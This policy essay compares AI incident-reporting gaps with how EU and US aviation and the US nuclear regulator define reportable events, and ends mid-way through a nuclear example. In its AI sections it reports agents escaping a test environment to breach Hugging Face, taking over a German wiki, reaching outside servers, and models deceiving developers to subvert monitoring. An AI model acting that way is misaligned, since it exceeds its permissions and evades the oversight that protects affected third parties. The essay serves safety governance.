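# Undefined reportable events and the failure to escalate AI incidents

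## What a reportable event is and how a warning travels through an AI company

A reportable event is one that a written rule requires a person or company to report to a named recipient within a set time. Regulators of airlines and nuclear plants publish lists of such events. The regulator has already decided that everything on the list matters, so a pilot or plant operator who sees a listed event only has to recognise it. Companies that build large AI models mostly have no comparable list. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, conceded in a September 2026 statement that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models. Engadget printed the statement in full in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

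Staff at an AI company may notice several kinds of event that seem worth raising. An unexpected evaluation result is a test outcome that the testers did not predict, such as a sudden jump in capability or a sign that the model detected the test. Anomalous agent behaviour is an action outside the task or permissions that operators gave an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. A misuse signal is evidence in usage data that a person may be using a model to cause harm.

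When an AI incident is reported late or not at all, one possible explanation is the lack of a list of reportable events. Other obvious explanations are poor detection and deliberate silence, which call for different remedies.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

"Event" is the neutral term for anything observed that might matter for safety, before anyone has classified it. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety boundary. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Official definitions separate these categories differently, and the choice of definition affects what people report.

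The reference wording for governments comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

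- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Each term also has a "serious" version, for deaths and similarly severe outcomes. Under these definitions, an agent that breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing has produced a hazard, not an incident, even though it has broken a safety boundary.

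Near misses also count as hazards, although they originally had their own tier. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier scheme and illustrates it with a self-driving car. A car on sale with known defects is a hazard. If it fails to stop at a junction and hits nobody, that is a near miss, and if it does identifiable harm, that is an incident. In a near miss, circumstances prevented the harm, not a safety measure. The OECD's experts later merged near misses into hazards because they found it too difficult to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing harm. That choice is defensible for compiling international statistics but awkward for a company that has to decide what to act on. The paper also gives poor training data as a possible hazard, so the category includes both a mediocre dataset and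 an agent that tried to switch off its own monitoring.

The OECD based its definitions on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, which differ on whether harm has to occur. Definitions written for AI differ on the same point. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that counts near misses as incidents. In their sequence of events, a hazard is a condition of the system, a situation arises when that condition meets an outside environment, and either a near miss or a harm event follows. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the line between a near miss and an incident as an open problem.

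| Definition | Term | Does harm that never happened count? |
|---|---|---|
| US NIST Cybersecurity Framework | cybersecurity incident | No: the event must have had an impact on the organisation |
| ISO 22301, on business continuity | incident | Yes, if the event could lead to disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| US civil aviation rules | incident | Yes, if the event could affect the safety of operations |
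| EU Medical Device Regulation | serious incident | Yes, if the event might have led to death or a serious decline in health |
| OECD | AI incident | No: unrealised harm falls under "hazard" |
| AI Incident Database, a public repository | AI incident | Yes: the definition includes a "near harm event" |
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | serious incident | Yes |
| EU AI Act, as adopted | serious incident | No |

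The wording of the adopted EU text and the database's definition comes from Sidhu and colleagues, and the other rows come from the two OECD papers. The last pair shows how much a few words can change what a definition covers. The European Commission's proposal covered any incident that "leads, might have led or might lead" to the listed harms. Legislators kept "leads" and dropped the rest, which excluded near misses.

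### Three ways to write a threshold

Since almost anything can be a hazard, a usable rule needs a threshold, the line an event must cross before a duty to escalate applies. (Escalation means passing a warning up to someone with more authority, inside the company or at a regulator.) Drafters can draw that line in three ways:

- By harm done: "Report any event in which the system causes a death or serious injury."
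- By a named condition: "Report any case in which an agent connects to a network outside its test environment."
- By someone's judgement of seriousness: "Report any event that you consider a significant risk to safety."

A harm threshold requires the least interpretation, at least when the harm is a death. But it is met only after the harm has occurred, which is too late for a warning, and it excludes nearly everything that happens in a test environment.

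If a rule names a specific condition, the duty to report can start as soon as someone observes it. The engineer needs to know only that the agent made the connection, not how dangerous it was. ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, takes this approach by defining an incident as an event that violates the system's security policy, whether or not it does damage. This approach works only if someone has thought of the condition beforehand.

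People using their judgement can catch surprises that no drafter foresaw, but two engineers can reach opposite conclusions about the same transcript. Perset and colleagues found this problem in severity scales generally. Scales in words tend to be vague and subjective, while numerical ones force arbitrary choices and are hard to apply across countries, since a loss threshold in US dollars may need adjusting for each country.

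Real rules mix the three. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, makes it reportable when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This is a named condition, but as Sidhu and colleagues quote the clause, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer can observe a deception, but whether it materially raises the risk of catastrophe is a matter of opinion that few engineers would probably feel entitled to settle alone.

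### The path of one warning

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is reading transcripts from a coding test. The agent fixed the bug it was assigned, but it also sent a request to an outside server, which the test setup should have blocked. Nothing broke. Job titles and the number of steps vary between companies, but in simplified form, a warning about this request goes through five steps.

The engineer decides whether the oddity is worth mentioning. She has the full transcript and a working knowledge of the test, which is the best evidence anyone will have. She probably does not know whether other teams have seen the same thing or whether any law applies. Automated monitoring has not replaced human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that humans reported 38.3% of them. That figure is for services in operation,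 and the share could be quite different for agents that misbehave in tests.

Her team lead decides whether this is a bug for the team to fix or a matter for someone outside the team. The lead has a short description to go on, and knows about the deadline and about earlier oddities that turned out to be misconfigured tests. Blocking the server and running the test again is sensible engineering, but the lead may then tell no one outside the team what happened.

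If the lead passes the warning on, the safety or security team triages it. Sidhu and colleagues describe triage as separating false positives from genuine incidents and assigning a severity level, which determines the response procedure. Triage staff are the first people who can see across projects and notice, for example, that agents on four other teams did the same thing this month. But they see the warning as a ticket in a long queue, and the industry has no standard classification for sorting it.

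The label they choose can strongly affect how quickly an incident is disclosed, as two OpenAI cases from 2026 show. In both, agents acted on other people's systems, but only one case was handled through a process that led to prompt disclosure. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI treated this as a security incident, followed the usual procedure for one and, by its own account, disclosed it publicly the next day. Earlier in the year, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI classed this as misalignment, the industry's term for unintended behaviour by a model. In a statement printed by Engadget, the company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and written it up in research publications.

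Company leaders decide whether to halt training or deployment, whether to tell affected outsiders, and whether to inform the public or a regulator. They work from a summary of the transcript with a severity label, along with legal advice and the cost of each option. A warning marked as minor during triage may never reach them.

The regulator decides whether to investigate, demand changes or alert other companies, based on what the company wrote and whatever journalists and whistleblowers supply. Some of the most developed international work concerns this stage. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, seven of them mandatory. These give a common format to someone who has already decided to report, but they don't much help the engineer with the transcript decide whether to report it.

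People further along this path have more authority but less first-hand knowledge, and the losses multiply with each decision. If each of the four decision-makers below the regulator passes on 80% of the warnings that deserve it, the regulator hears of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41 of them, or about two in five. The 80% is invented, and the four decisions are not really independent, because a low severity label also sways the leadership. Still, a company full of fairly conscientious people can lose most of its warnings this way. A named condition is appealing because it leaves less to judgment. If a rule makes every connection outside the test environment reportable, the engineer's observation is enough to establish that the event is reportable, and the people above her have much less to decide.

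### Three failures that look alike from outside

Outsiders can see only that a company reported an event late or not at all. This can happen because nobody noticed the event, because someone noticed it but did not escalate it, or because the leaders knew about it and did not disclose it. The evidence that would distinguish these cases is internal, such as a monitoring log with no alert, a ticket somebody closed as minor, or a briefing to executives.

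Better monitoring is the natural remedy when nobody notices an event. When leaders know about an event and keep quiet, legal duties with penalties and protection for whistleblowers are more useful. A missing definition matters most when someone sees an event and doesn't report it, because that person had the evidence but no rule requiring them to report it.

The separation is not complete. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor, so a bad definition can also cause events to go unseen. Leaders who would rather not disclose an event can use the lack of a definition as an excuse, which is one way to read the wiki episode. A Reuters story, which ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), reported that OpenAI officials had learnt of the episode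 weeks before September and kept it secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the episode resembled cases of misalignment it had already shared, and that no clear standard existed for reporting such things. On 16 September it published its own standard, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months.

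Both accounts could be true. OpenAI gave its explanation only after Reuters broke the story, which is a good reason to discount it somewhat. But a company with a written rule about agents acting on third-party websites could not easily have offered it. Neither account covers when anyone at OpenAI first saw the agents' activity on the wiki. Outside researchers traced that activity back to mid-May, and OpenAI did not give a date in its statement. The edits may have gone unseen for weeks, or an engineer may have seen them early and taken them for another quirk of a test run.

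## How aviation names the events that must be reported

Two laws govern the reporting of safety events in European Union aviation. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) sets out who must report, to whom and by when. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) contains the occurrence list, the published list of events that people must always report. Both laws use "occurrence" for a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so if nobody corrects it, so the term includes near misses.

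### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The duty falls first on individuals, in seven groups:

- the pilot in command, or the next crew member in the chain of command if the pilot cannot report;
- people who design, build, maintain or modify aircraft;
- people who sign an aircraft back into service;
- air traffic staff;
- airport safety staff;
- technicians who install or maintain navigation facilities;
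- ground handlers, who fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft.

Each of them has 72 hours to report an event after becoming aware of it, barring exceptional circumstances. They normally report through their employer's system or, failing that, directly to a public authority. The employer then has another 72 hours to send the details to the national aviation authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified the company. If the employer first learns of the event from the report, the authority should receive the details within six days.

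The company must also analyse what happened. If it finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the original report, and its final results, in principle, within three months. It must check that the remedy worked and tell its staff what it did. The authority monitors this process and can require further action.

Every company, every member state and EASA must each also run a voluntary channel for events that are not on the list, hazards that someone merely perceives, and reports from people outside the seven groups, such as cabin attendants. Reporting is voluntary for the individual, but a company that holds a voluntary report that may involve a safety risk must pass the details on "in a timely manner". Someone at the company, rather than the person who noticed the problem, has to judge whether there may be a risk.

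### What is on the list

The Commission divided the list into five annexes by type of work so that people could find the entries that concern them. Annex I covers flight operations; Annex II covers design, manufacture and maintenance; Annex III covers air navigation services; and Annex IV covers airports and ground handling. Annex V is a simpler list for light aircraft, gliders and balloons. The original 2015 text had about 230 entries, and the Commission has since amended it.

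Many of the reports are repeats, because one event can have several witnesses. Runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be) are on the parts of the list for pilots, controllers and airport staff. Suppose a pilot and a controller each independently report 80% of the incursions they both see (the 80% is again invented). The authority then hears of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of them. Each additional witness makes the authority more likely to find out, unlike each additional person in the AI company's chain, who could stop the warning.

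Five entries from the different annexes show how much, or how little, they leave to the person reporting:

| Entry | Annex | What the reporter has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Any rejected take-off" | I, flight operations | Nothing |
| "Fuel dumping" | III, air navigation | Nothing |
| "Unintended permanent extinction of the pilot light" | V, balloons | Nothing |
| "Serious damage to Electrical Wiring Interconnection System" | II, maintenance | Whether the damage is serious |
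| "Significant spillage during fuelling operations" | IV, ground handling | How large a spill is significant |

Some other entries are defined by automatic warnings. A pilot must report any activation of the stall warning and any "resolution advisory", which is an instruction from the collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. A few entries set numerical thresholds. For example, an unintentional deviation from the assigned track becomes reportable at 10 nautical miles, or at twice the required navigation accuracy if that is less.

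Many entries still leave the reporter some discretion, but it is narrow. In the flight operations annex, 9 of the 73 entries apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or a person, and others depend on words like "significant", "prolonged" or "inadequate". A fueller who sees a spill, for example, already knows that spills are on the list and only has to decide whether this one is big enough. Annexes I to IV also each contain a catch-all clause for serious events that no entry names. It requires people to report any event in which human performance contributed, or could have contributed, to an accident or serious incident.

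The Commission set the thresholds lower for airliners than for small aircraft. An airline pilot has to report every bird strike, while the pilot of a simple light aircraft reports one only if it damaged the aircraft or disabled something essential. Under Annex IV, failing to report a significant change in an airport's operating conditions is itself a reportable event if the failure endangered someone or could have done so.

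The 2014 regulation requires people to report occurrences in its categories that "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety". Read literally, this would let a pilot argue that a harmless rejected take-off poses no significant risk and needs no report. But the title of the implementing regulation describes the occurrences it lists as "to be mandatorily reported". This suggests that the pilot must report the event anyway, which seems the better reading. In the *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), European Commission staff could not tell whether people were reporting all relevant occurrences, partly because it is hard to measure whether some events pose a significant risk and so belong in the system.

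### One rejected take-off

Suppose an airliner is accelerating for take-off at 9 a.m. on a Monday when a door warning lights up. The captain brakes and returns to the gate, where a mechanic finds a faulty sensor. The flight leaves an hour late and nobody is hurt. Under the European Union's regulation, the report then takes this route:

1. The captain finds "any rejected take-off" in Annex I and files a report in the airline's system by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
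2. A member of staff whom the airline has designated to handle reports independently records the event and gives it a risk classification. Colleagues see the captain's name only if the investigation makes that absolutely necessary.
3. The airline sends the details to the national authority within 72 hours of learning of the event, which means by Sunday morning if the captain's report was the first it heard.
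4. The authority reviews the risk classification and stores the report without names. Within 30 days of storing it, the authority copies it to a central European database, which aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU can search.
5. The airline analyses the event. If it discovers, say, that the same sensor has failed on three of its other aircraft, it sends the authority its preliminary findings within 30 days of the captain's report.

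The captain did not have to decide whether a false alarm was worth reporting. Her manager did not have to decide whether it was a repair job or a safety matter, and the airline did not have to judge whether the authority would want to know. Staff at an AI company mostly have to make all three decisions themselves.

The airline still judges how serious the event was, but it must forward the report either way, and the authority can correct its judgement. If the airline wrongly rates the faulty sensor as trivial, the report is still in a database where an analyst may find the same fault at another airline.

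### Shorter lists in the United States and at ICAO

The US list is much shorter. The eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, from the online text of US federal regulations, requires an aircraft's operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of twelve kinds of serious incident. These include an in-flight fire, a flight control failure, damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft, and a complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays ("excluding flickering"). A rejected take-off is not on the list. The operator has to file a written report on a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one. The NTSB mainly needs to learn quickly of events it may want to investigate, whereas the European authorities also collect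 minor events to find patterns.

Collision warnings show how hard it can be to set a reporting threshold. The European list includes every resolution advisory. The NTSB (2010) added only certain types to the US list, and it revised the wording after public comments to make the rule "complete, comprehensible, and enforceable". Operators had to report advisories in Class A airspace, where controllers direct all the traffic. They also had to report any advisory on a flight under instrument flight rules if obeying it was necessary to avert "a substantial risk of collision".

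*NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, pointed out that the rule did not define a substantial risk. The NTSB suggested using another agency's definition of a near mid-air collision as guidance. Under that definition, either two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reported a collision hazard. The second criterion leaves the crew to decide whether the risk was substantial.

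Five years later, after reviewing the reports it had received, the NTSB dropped the Class A requirement in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2015) because it could meet its safety objective without those notifications. Airline and pilot associations supported the change. This was a sensible way to cut paperwork, but it removed the test that required no judgement. An operator now has to estimate how likely a collision was before it knows whether it must report.

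The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines a serious incident in its standards as one in which there was a high probability of an accident. An attachment gives typical examples, including near collisions that required an avoidance manoeuvre, take-offs from a closed runway, and fires on board, even if the crew put them out. The list is guidance for applying the definition and is not exhaustive, so an event that resembles none of the examples can still qualify, but someone has to estimate how likely an accident was.

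### TWA 514 and protection from blame

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Dulles airport near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the flight for its approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, lower than the high ground ahead. The NTSB found that unclear air traffic control procedures had led pilots and controllers to understand the clearance differently.

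About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the way to the same airport and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to a new safety programme at their company, and United warned its own pilots. The warning did not reach other airlines because no system existed for passing it on, and nobody had made such an event reportable outside the company. Since the crew noticed the error and reported it, neither poor detection nor deliberate silence explains the failure.

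The main American remedy was a voluntary, confidential reporting system rather than a longer mandatory list. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began collecting reports from pilots, controllers and others in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA also generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an inadvertent violation, though not for crimes or accidents.

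People reporting under a mandatory list need similar protection, perhaps more, because many of the entries describe somebody's mistake. The European Commission's list includes flying with the wrong altimeter setting, failing to follow the correct emergency procedure and assembling components incorrectly. The person with the duty to report is often the one who made the error. A clear definition removes the excuse that the event did not seem reportable, but not the fear of punishment, so a frightened mechanic may still fix the part without reporting the error.

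The European Union's regulation deals with this through "just culture". Front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but they can be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Authorities may not bring legal proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report, and the report cannot be used as evidence against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative cases. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. National criminal law can override some of them, and injured third parties can still sue.

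Under the regulation's preamble, someone who intentionally fails to report an event they had a duty to report should lose this protection and face penalties if another person's report of it mentions them. Reporting is therefore the safer choice for a mechanic who knows that a colleague saw the error.

### Reporting before and after the 2014 law

The EU had mandatory reporting before 2014, under a 2003 directive that left much of the detail to member states. According to the European Commission's evaluation, an earlier assessment had found that states differed in what they required people to report, so their reporting levels also differed. The assessment also found that the obligations were not clear enough and that individuals feared repercussions. The 2014 regulation addressed unclear definitions and fear of blame together.

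The central European database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a rise of roughly 45%. More flights would have produced some of that growth anyway, so a contractor projected the 2009 to 2015 trends forward, using air traffic and other variables, and compared the projection with the actual figures. Reporting exceeded the forecast in every part of aviation with a duty to report, and reports were about 10% more complete than they would otherwise have been.

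This is reasonable evidence that the regulation as a whole increased reporting, but little evidence of how much of the increase came from the list. The same law introduced a common list, protection for reporters and a requirement to set up channels for voluntary reports. Most member states also store mandatory and voluntary reports together, so the evaluation could not determine whether the additional reports concerned listed events. There is also no count of the events that went unreported.

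The evidence that the regulation improved safety is weaker. Commission staff wrote that more reporting may have contributed to fewer accidents, but that it was impossible to conclude this with certainty. The European Commission's news announcement *Aviation safety evaluation confirms continued relevance* (2021) stated without qualification that the regulation had contributed to safer aviation, but the staff's more cautious wording reflects the data better.

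Respondents to a survey for the European Commission's evaluation also disagreed about how complete the reporting was. Of the 71 respondents, 45 believed that the system collected all occurrences that endanger safety or could do so, and 41 thought that it gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. National authorities were more positive than the companies and associations, which said that some events still went unreported. The companies' doubts deserve more weight here because companies are closer to the events and authorities made up about a third of the respondents. Some organisations reported less than others, partly because they had to build their reporting systems from scratch, and some admitted that they had no voluntary channel.

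Protection from blame was the weakest part in practice. The Commission identified 11 member states that had failed to designate a body to enforce it, and began legal action. Only 4 of 31 participants at an industry workshop knew whether their country had such a body, and some described cases that seemed to contradict the principle. Removing names does not always protect the person who filed a report, because colleagues in a small company can often guess who it was from the circumstances. Only seven states had made any arrangement with prosecutors and courts about how they could use the data. These gaps make it harder to attribute the remaining under-reporting to definitions, because an airline mechanic in 2019 had a detailed list of reportable events but might reasonably have doubted the promised protection.

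People who did report often heard nothing back. Of 25 industry representatives at a workshop, 23 said it was unclear what happened to reports once they reached the authority. Workload may be part of the reason. National authorities complained that the detailed rules for collecting, processing and storing reports left them little time for analysis and follow-up.

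## How nuclear power defines reportable events and keeps revising them

American nuclear plants report events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them. The NRC has been rewording its list of reportable events for more than forty years, partly because it kept receiving reports it could not use. It has also recorded which definitions plant operators found unclear and why it replaced them.

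### Telephone calls and written reports

The main list of reportable events is in two sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.72 requires a plant to telephone the NRC's operations centre promptly, so that the agency can respond while an event is still going on. Section 50.73 requires a written report within 60 days, which the NRC uses to look for patterns and early signs of more serious accidents. The NRC's 2013 manual *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022) explains how to apply both sections.

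| Deadline | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| Call within 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| Call within 4 hours | Staff start a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications require; a running reactor has an unplanned scram (a rapid shutdown); the plant plans a press release about a safety matter |
| Call within 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a contaminated person goes to an outside hospital for treatment |
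| Written report within 60 days | The plant operated in a condition that its technical specifications prohibit; a single cause disabled two independent parts of one safety system |

Most events that require a call also require a written report. A press release requires only a call, because the NRC mainly wants to be ready for questions from the public.

The 60 days generally start when a technician sees the problem, even if an engineer or supervisor reviews it later. A plant must also report events that it discovers up to three years after they happened. It must report through the official channel even if its staff have already discussed the event with the NRC's resident inspector. Some plant staff wrongly believed that this discussion was enough.

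A separate section, 50.9, is a catch-all clause. It requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information that has significant implications for public health and safety and that no other rule covers. The duty depends on the company judging the information significant, but the NRC wrote when it adopted the clause that a company "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The company's efforts to evaluate the information can show that the company considered it significant.

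### How technical specifications define normal operation

Both reporting rules rely on a plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. The specifications state which equipment must work, how long it may be out of service, and what the operators must do when that time runs out.

In one case from the NRC's manual, a battery charger failed a routine test while the plant was running at full power. The specifications gave the staff two hours to repair it or begin shutting down. They missed the limit and started to reduce power, so they had to call the NRC. They then fixed the charger and stopped the shutdown at 96% power. Because they never completed the shutdown, the plant did not have to submit a written report. Nobody on shift had to judge how dangerous a broken battery charger was, because the two-hour limit already reflected its importance to safety.

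The specifications also make some near misses reportable. Suppose they allow a standby component to be out of service for 7 days, after which the plant has 8 hours to shut down. The component fails a monthly test, and a review finds that mechanics assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier. The plant has exceeded the limit by more than three weeks, so it must file a written report even if it repairs the component immediately and never needed it during those 30 days.

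Often nobody knows when a fault began, so the NRC tells plants what to assume. If an on-time test finds a fault, the plant assumes the fault began at the time of the test, unless it has firm evidence that the fault is older. If the test was late, the plant assumes the fault began when the test was due. This keeps routine faults off the list of reportable events without rewarding plants for testing late.

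Some entries depend instead on a plant's procedures. A plant must report when certain safety systems start, unless a procedure listed the start at that step beforehand. In one case, a technician caused a short circuit during a calibration, and an emergency diesel generator started automatically, as designed. The plant still had to report the start because the calibration procedure did not list it.

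Other entries leave a good deal to judgement. Plants must report a natural event that poses an "actual threat" to safety. For tornadoes, the manual lists factors such as size, location and path, but sets no limits. Plants must report a major forest fire that clearly threatens the plant, but not a small brush fire in a remote part of the site. For events between these two, operators must use what the NRC calls engineering judgement.

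### Emergency action levels

Nuclear plants' emergency plans set thresholds in advance, called emergency action levels, for declaring one of four emergency classes. From least to most severe, the classes are notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Many thresholds are instrument readings, such as a temperature or a radiation level, so an operator can compare the plan with the control panel. Others are observable events or judgements about how a situation will develop.

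A forest fire near one plant met both kinds of threshold. Smoke and heat apparently disrupted the power lines, and the reactor shut down automatically. The plant declared an unusual event based on a high temperature measured in the drywell, the enclosure around the reactor vessel. It also declared an alert based on a prediction that the fire might affect the plant further.

After an earthquake in Southern California, another plant declared an unusual event and called the NRC within 30 minutes, although its instruments measured an acceleration of less than 0.02 g. Staff inspected the plant, found it in order and ended the emergency. They filed no written report because the earthquake had not posed an actual threat. The NRC found out quickly because the threshold for calling was low, and the plant avoided unnecessary paperwork because the threshold for a written report was higher.

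At an alert or above, the plant also has to switch on an automatic data link within an hour. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the link sends readings such as reactor pressure, water level and radiation to the operations centre. The NRC can then check the plant's account of the emergency against its instrument readings.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

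Much of this system is a response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Engineers had described the accident's central mistake more than a year earlier.

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Operators also used the tank's water level to judge how much water was in the whole cooling system. Pressure fell as coolant escaped, but the level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took this to mean that the system had plenty of water, and they shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

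The warning then moved around inside Babcock & Wilcox for most of a year. The Kemeny Commission, the panel that President Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island, collected the memos as exhibits for its hearings:

1. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer, proposed sending customers guidance on when operators could safely turn off the emergency pumps. James Walters, in the department that dealt with customers, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training.
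2. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, wrote to the licensing manager, James Taylor. Dunn called the matter very serious and proposed allowing operators to turn off the pumps under only two conditions, which he defined by flow, pressure and temperature. He later sent Taylor a second memo.
3. In August 1978, Donald Hallman, also on the customer side, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, the manager of plant integration, to get the technical question settled. It was still open the following March.

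The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recounts that an NRC official had also pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978, and that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had analysed the same misleading combination of signals. Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, took nine months to answer the engineer. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC warned the companies that ran the plants about the operators' mistake.

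At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the emergency pumps. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that over a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. The group concludes that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the company if the operators had left the pumps on.

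Several people had seen the danger and written it down, so poor detection does not explain this failure. A longer list of reportable events might not have prevented it either, because the NRC already knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and had investigated it. Kelly and Dunn were trying to pass on a conclusion about how operators would behave in a worse accident, which does not obviously fit on a list of events. A rule could have required someone to answer Dunn by a certain date, but it would have covered how to handle warnings rather than which events to report.

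### What the revisions of 1983, 2000 and 2013 fixed

The NRC first responded in February 1980 by ordering plants, without asking for comments beforehand, to report twelve types of significant event immediately. Many of those who commented afterwards called the rule vague or too broad. In its notice of the rule that replaced it, the NRC admitted that several categories of report had been of no use to the agency (DeYoung, 1983). For example, plants had to call if a worker went to hospital with chest pains unrelated to radiation, if a security computer failed for a few minutes, or if a reading from a ventilation stack rose a few percent while radiation remained 100,000 times below the limit.

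The NRC proposed a clearer version in 1981 and received twenty letters about it, fifteen of them from companies that owned or ran nuclear plants. Several objections concerned single phrases:

| 1981 draft | Objection | 1983 rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Immediate shutdown" | Technical specifications do not use the term | The start of any shutdown that the technical specifications require |
| A release that leads to the evacuation of a building | Unclear, covers minor spills, and might make staff reluctant to evacuate | An event that significantly hampers staff in duties needed for safe operation |
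| An event that "explicitly threatens" the plant | Unclear what level of threat counts | An event that poses an "actual threat" |
| "Extensive onsite contamination" | Vague | Transport of a contaminated person to an outside medical facility |

The first and last changes replaced a description with something staff could look up or observe. The other two still required judgement, though the NRC added examples. The objection about evacuations matters for anyone drafting a list of reportable events, because people may hesitate to take a safety measure if it triggers a report.

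The 1983 rule also introduced the four-hour deadline. The NRC chose four hours so that staff on shift during the event would probably make the call while they still remembered it well. Some operators had called scrams "non-events", but the agency kept them on the list because earlier reports of scrams had helped it identify safety problems. It told operators that its policy was for them to report doubtful cases.

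The NRC (2000) next cut reports of events with little or no safety significance. Its most disputed change concerned "engineered safety features", the systems that limit the consequences of an accident. Plants had to report whenever any such feature started up, but their safety documents differed on which systems qualified, so the same event could be reportable at one plant and not at another. Several plants left out their emergency diesel generators, which the NRC considered highly important, while most included some ventilation systems that mattered less.

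The NRC replaced the general term with a list of named systems. Most commenters had objected and preferred to rely on each plant's own documents, which they considered clearer and simpler, but this would have kept the differences between plants. The agency also rejected keeping the general term in the rule and putting the list in its guidance, because people would interpret the term differently. It expected the named list to add some reports at particular plants but reduce the total.

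Operators had more success against another proposal, which would have required them to report a "significantly degraded" component if similar components could have the same fault. They argued that the phrase was unclear and that they would have to check every component failure against it. The NRC narrowed the requirement to cases where a single cause "could have prevented" two or more parts of different systems from performing their safety functions. "Could have prevented" also requires judgement, but operators had been applying those words under other reporting requirements since the 1980s.

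The 2013 edition of NUREG-1022 revised the reporting guidance without changing the rules. Ambiguous guidance in the previous edition had kept the NRC from settling several reporting questions quickly. The NRC held public meetings and resolved these questions by consulting first the text of the rule, then the explanation published with it, and then other guidance.

In one worked example, a plant sends a laboratory a charcoal sample from a filter that cleans the control room's air, and learns on day 20 that the filter has failed. The specifications allow one filter to be out of service for 7 days, after which the plant has 6 hours to shut down. The plant therefore has to report a prohibited condition, even though its staff could not have known about the failure while they waited for the result.

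### How the NRC settled a disputed scram

Another case in the manual began when a breaker problem stopped both pumps that circulate water through a reactor's core. Under these conditions, the power in this type of reactor can start to oscillate. The plant's written procedure required operators to scram the reactor, and they did so without complications. The plant called the NRC but later withdrew the report.

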